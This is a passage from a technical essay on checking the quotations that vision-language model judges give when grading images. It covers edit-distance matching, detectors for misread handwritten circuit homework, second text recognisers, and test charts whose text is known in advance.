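If the judge works from the image, evaluators can withhold the transcript and use it to test the judge's rationale. A mistake in the transcript then does less harm, because it causes a false alarm that a person can resolve by checking the image. The test has five steps.

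1. Extract every claim in the rationale about text in the image, along with any label, such as "total". This is easier if the judge has to list its quotations separately. Quotations from the answer go into a separate comparison with the answer.
2. Remove harmless differences from both texts, such as extra spaces or two LaTeX commands for the same symbol. Leave spelling, digits, decimal points and signs alone.
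3. Find the stretch of the transcript that is closest to the quotation, and count the edits between them.
4. Tolerate small differences in ordinary words, but require an exact match for numbers, signs, units and words such as "not".
5. Flag the verdict if any quotation fails, and have a person compare it with the image.

The third step uses a standard algorithm. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i characters of the quotation and any stretch of the transcript that ends at character j. Then

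D(i, j) = min[D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c]

where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't. The program starts with D(0, j) = 0, so that a match can begin anywhere in the transcript, and D(i, 0) = i. The smallest value in the last row is the distance, d. For a quotation of n characters, the similarity is

1 − d / n

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, use this measure to check the lettering in generated charts.

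The solution with the dropped minus sign is a good test case. The student differentiated v(t) = c₁e^(−t) + c₂e^(−3t) and set t to 0, which gave v′(0) = −c₁ − 3c₂ = 0. Suppose a judge quotes this line in its rationale as "v′(0) = c₁ − 3c₂ = 0" and deducts a point for a wrong sign.

The quotation has 14 characters without spaces and is one edit away from the transcript, so the similarity is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. It would pass with the tolerance of 0.90 for ordinary text, but the stricter rule for signs catches the difference, so the program flags the verdict. The student's next lines confirm that the transcript is right. They give c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −1, which satisfy the equation in the transcript (−3 + 3 = 0) but not the one in the rationale (3 + 3 = 6).

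The next table applies the same tolerance to other quotations.

| Transcript | Quotation | Edits | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOTAL 18.40 | TOTAL 13.40 | 1 | 0.91 | Fails the rule for numbers |
| Thank you for your visit | Thank you for your vlsit | 1 | 0.96 | Passes |
| 18.40 | 8.40 | 0 | 1.00 | Passes unless the program compares whole numbers |

In the last row, "8.40" is part of "18.40", so a simple program that looks for the closest stretch of text finds a perfect match and misses the difference. The program has to extend each match to the whole number before comparing. Negations need the stricter rule because they are short. Leaving out "not" and the space after it takes four edits, which a tolerance of 0.90 would allow in any quotation of 40 characters or more.

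The program also has to check that each number belongs with its label. If a judge gives the total as 4.50, the number is on the receipt, but it is the price of the cheese. The program can't find an error in a rationale that quotes nothing or ignores a line of the student's work. Anyone who reports the share of correct quotations should also report how many verdicts had a quotation to check.

### Snippets from the model's own transcript

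In two-stage grading, a quotation can match the transcript exactly and still misstate what the student wrote. After GPT-5.1 had graded a circuit solution, Sun and colleagues asked it to support each deduction with an exact snippet "copied from the student's Markdown". This Markdown is a text file that a model transcribed from the student's handwriting.

If that model dropped a minus sign, the snippet also lacks it. The distance between the snippet and the model's transcript is then zero, which shows only that the grader copied the transcript correctly. To detect the misreading, a program has to compare the snippet with a transcript from another source.

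In one of the published grading reports, GPT-5.1 deducted 0.01 points because the student's equations lead to a small negative value for B, and it cited the snippet "B = 350". The quotation is precise and the calculation is sound, but a reader can't tell from the report whether the student wrote 350.

### Finding misreadings in circuit homework

Counting edits works poorly for mathematics, where the same value can take many forms. For example, 189/(21/2) equals 189 × (2/21), but the strings differ considerably. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only differences in meaning. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the transcripts, instructing it to ignore differences such as 100 mH in place of 0.1 H but to report a missing unit in a final answer.

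To validate this detector, an expert marked the errors in 186 transcripts, which three models made from one solution to each of the 62 problems. The detector found 296 of the 326 errors that the expert marked, a recall of 0.908. It also reported 26 errors that the expert had not marked, so its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.919 (296/322). Sun and colleagues write that most of the disagreements involved ambiguous items. These results suggest that a language model can compare two texts well, but this method requires a reference transcript for each solution.

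Sun and colleagues used a different detector to improve grading for new students, who had no reference transcripts. GPT-5.1 received the problem, the correct final answer and the model's transcript, and checked the transcript for signs of misreading. A single line that doesn't fit the lines around it counts as a likely misreading, while an error that carries through to later lines counts as the student's own. If adding a minus sign makes the working consistent, the detector treats the sign as lost in transcription. Sun and colleagues do not report this detector's precision or recall, and the first detector's figures don't apply to it.

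The regrading described earlier relied on this detector, and the course's teaching assistant graded the uncertain cases. The test covered 821 solutions by 18 students whose work had not contributed to the detector's rules.

| Source of the transcripts | Agreement on points before | Agreement on points after | Solutions sent to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.91% | 74.42% | 3.3% |
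| GPT-5.1 | 66.87% | 75.76% | 4.4% |

The gains amount to about 37 and 73 solutions, and the assistant graded about 27 and 36. Even if every grade the assistant gave turned a disagreement into an agreement, the automatic regrading would account for at least 10 and 37 of the gains. The regrading therefore seems to help, though the assistant may account for most of the gain in the first case.

Sun and colleagues consider the result comparable to the 74.46% agreement reached by grading from expert transcripts. That figure is from a different group of students, whose work seems to have been harder to grade from a model's transcripts. With GPT-5.1's transcripts, agreement before any regrading was 61.99% in that group and 66.87% in this one.

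More importantly, the regrading skipped solutions with full marks, including any in which the transcript had corrected a student's mistake. The test therefore can't show how many false acceptances remained.

The detector's rules may even add grading errors. Under one rule, an error in the middle of the working counts as a misreading if the final answer is correct. Suppose one student writes −c₁ and the model drops the minus sign, while another student forgets the sign but copies the right constants from a friend. Their transcripts are identical, so both errors count as misreadings, and the second student gets back a mark that the initial grader was right to deduct. Only the handwriting shows which student left out the sign. Teachers who use such a system should compare random samples of the full-mark solutions and the restored marks with the original pages.

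### A second text recogniser

When there is no human transcript, a program can compare the judge's quotations with the output of separate text-recognition software. A reviewer can use the mismatches to find passages to check, though a mismatch alone doesn't show which reading is wrong.

Hong and Zhou (2026) compared two text recognition programs, PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR, in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They had image generators render Wikipedia passages as plain pages, then measured how far each program's output differed from the original passage. For pages from GPT-Image-1.5 at medium quality, the character error rates were 9.1% and 9.6%. For pages from Flux.2, which often adds text that isn't in the passage, they were 135% and 155%.

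Hong and Zhou conclude that the choice of program has little effect on their results. That is reasonable for averages over many pages, but two programs with the same error rate can disagree about a particular digit. The rates also include the image generators' mistakes, so they don't measure how accurately the programs read.

Quotations of mathematics are harder to check because text-recognition programs sometimes fail on mathematical expressions. For this reason, Hong and Zhou had GPT-5.2 read the pages that contained reasoning. Checks of handwritten equations will also often rely on another vision-language model, which may be biased toward the same readings as the judge.

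Vision-language models can also fail to recognise that text is unreadable. Hong and Zhou had GPT-4.1 estimate the share of clear characters on each page and compared its estimates with human ratings of 400 pages. On eight pages, people found more than 30% of the characters unreadable, but GPT-4.1 rated about 95% as clear. Removing these pages as outliers raised the correlation from 0.785 to 0.920. But these pages matter most for checking quotations, because a model that rates a blurred word as clear is unlikely to mark it as uncertain.

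### Why two readers can agree on a wrong digit

Suppose a student wrote a 5 and the judge quotes it as a 3. If the judge's error was random, a second reader is unlikely to repeat it. A second reader that misreads 2% of digits, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, will also read the 5 as a 3 about 0.2% of the time, so comparing the two readings catches about 99.8% of such errors.

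The chance of a match is much higher if a 3 would make the sum on the page correct, because the arithmetic then biases both readers toward a 3. At the 8% repair rate discussed earlier, an independent second reader would confirm 8% of the judge's repairs, and one that tends to repair the same equations would confirm more. High agreement on ordinary pages doesn't rule out these shared repairs, because most of those pages contain nothing to repair.

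A majority vote among similar readers can fail too. In Reducto's example, it would have turned "Primany" into "Primary".

A second transcription method is more useful if it works differently from the first. For clean print, a traditional program such as Tesseract is a good choice because it never restored a scrambled English word to its correct spelling in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. With handwriting, cropping works better for a single disputed digit than for a whole page, because it removes useful context along with the misleading arithmetic.

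### Images whose text is known in advance

Researchers can also start with the text and make the image from it. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published BasicChartBench, which tests how well models draw charts. A program turned the specifications of its 840 charts into 52,169 questions about details such as the title, labels and values.

The judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answers each question from the image without seeing the specification, so it can't copy the expected answer. Fixed rules then compare its answers with the specification. To measure the judge's errors, Wang and colleagues also gave it charts that a program had drawn correctly from the same specifications. It answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, including 99.2% of those about text and 96.5% of those that required reading a value from a bar or other mark. Text had to match exactly, but a value could be off by 5 units or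 10%.

Wang and colleagues treat the remaining 1.7% as a bound on the error that the judge adds to a score. The bound holds for clean, correct charts, but the judge may do worse on the distorted ones that image generators produce. Tests on correct charts also can't detect repair, where the judge writes the expected text instead of the text in the image, because in a correct chart the two are the same.

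Charts with planted errors are a better test. Wang and colleagues redrew a chart with one property changed, for example with two colours swapped, to see whether a model reports what the chart shows or what someone requested. The model they were training answered 60.0% of the questions about the changed property correctly at first and 96.6% after one round of training. They did not report such a test for the external judge.

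Good results on these charts did not fully carry over to images the model generated itself. After two rounds of training, the model marked 53.0% of the requirements as met in its own images, while the external judge marked 44.2% as met. Nobody checked these images by hand, and a length limit cut off about 12% of the judge's answers, so it is unclear which was right. The gap still shows that a reader needs testing on the kind of image it will judge.

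A developer testing a judge that marks photographed receipts can print receipts with known text, photograph them with ordinary phones and mix them in with the real ones. For handwriting, people can copy out prepared solutions, as they did for FERMAT. Some of these control images should contain mistakes that a judge might correct. For example, a receipt could list items at 9.80, 4.10 and 4.50 above a printed total of 13.40. A judge that quotes the total as 18.40 has written the sum of the items instead of the printed number.
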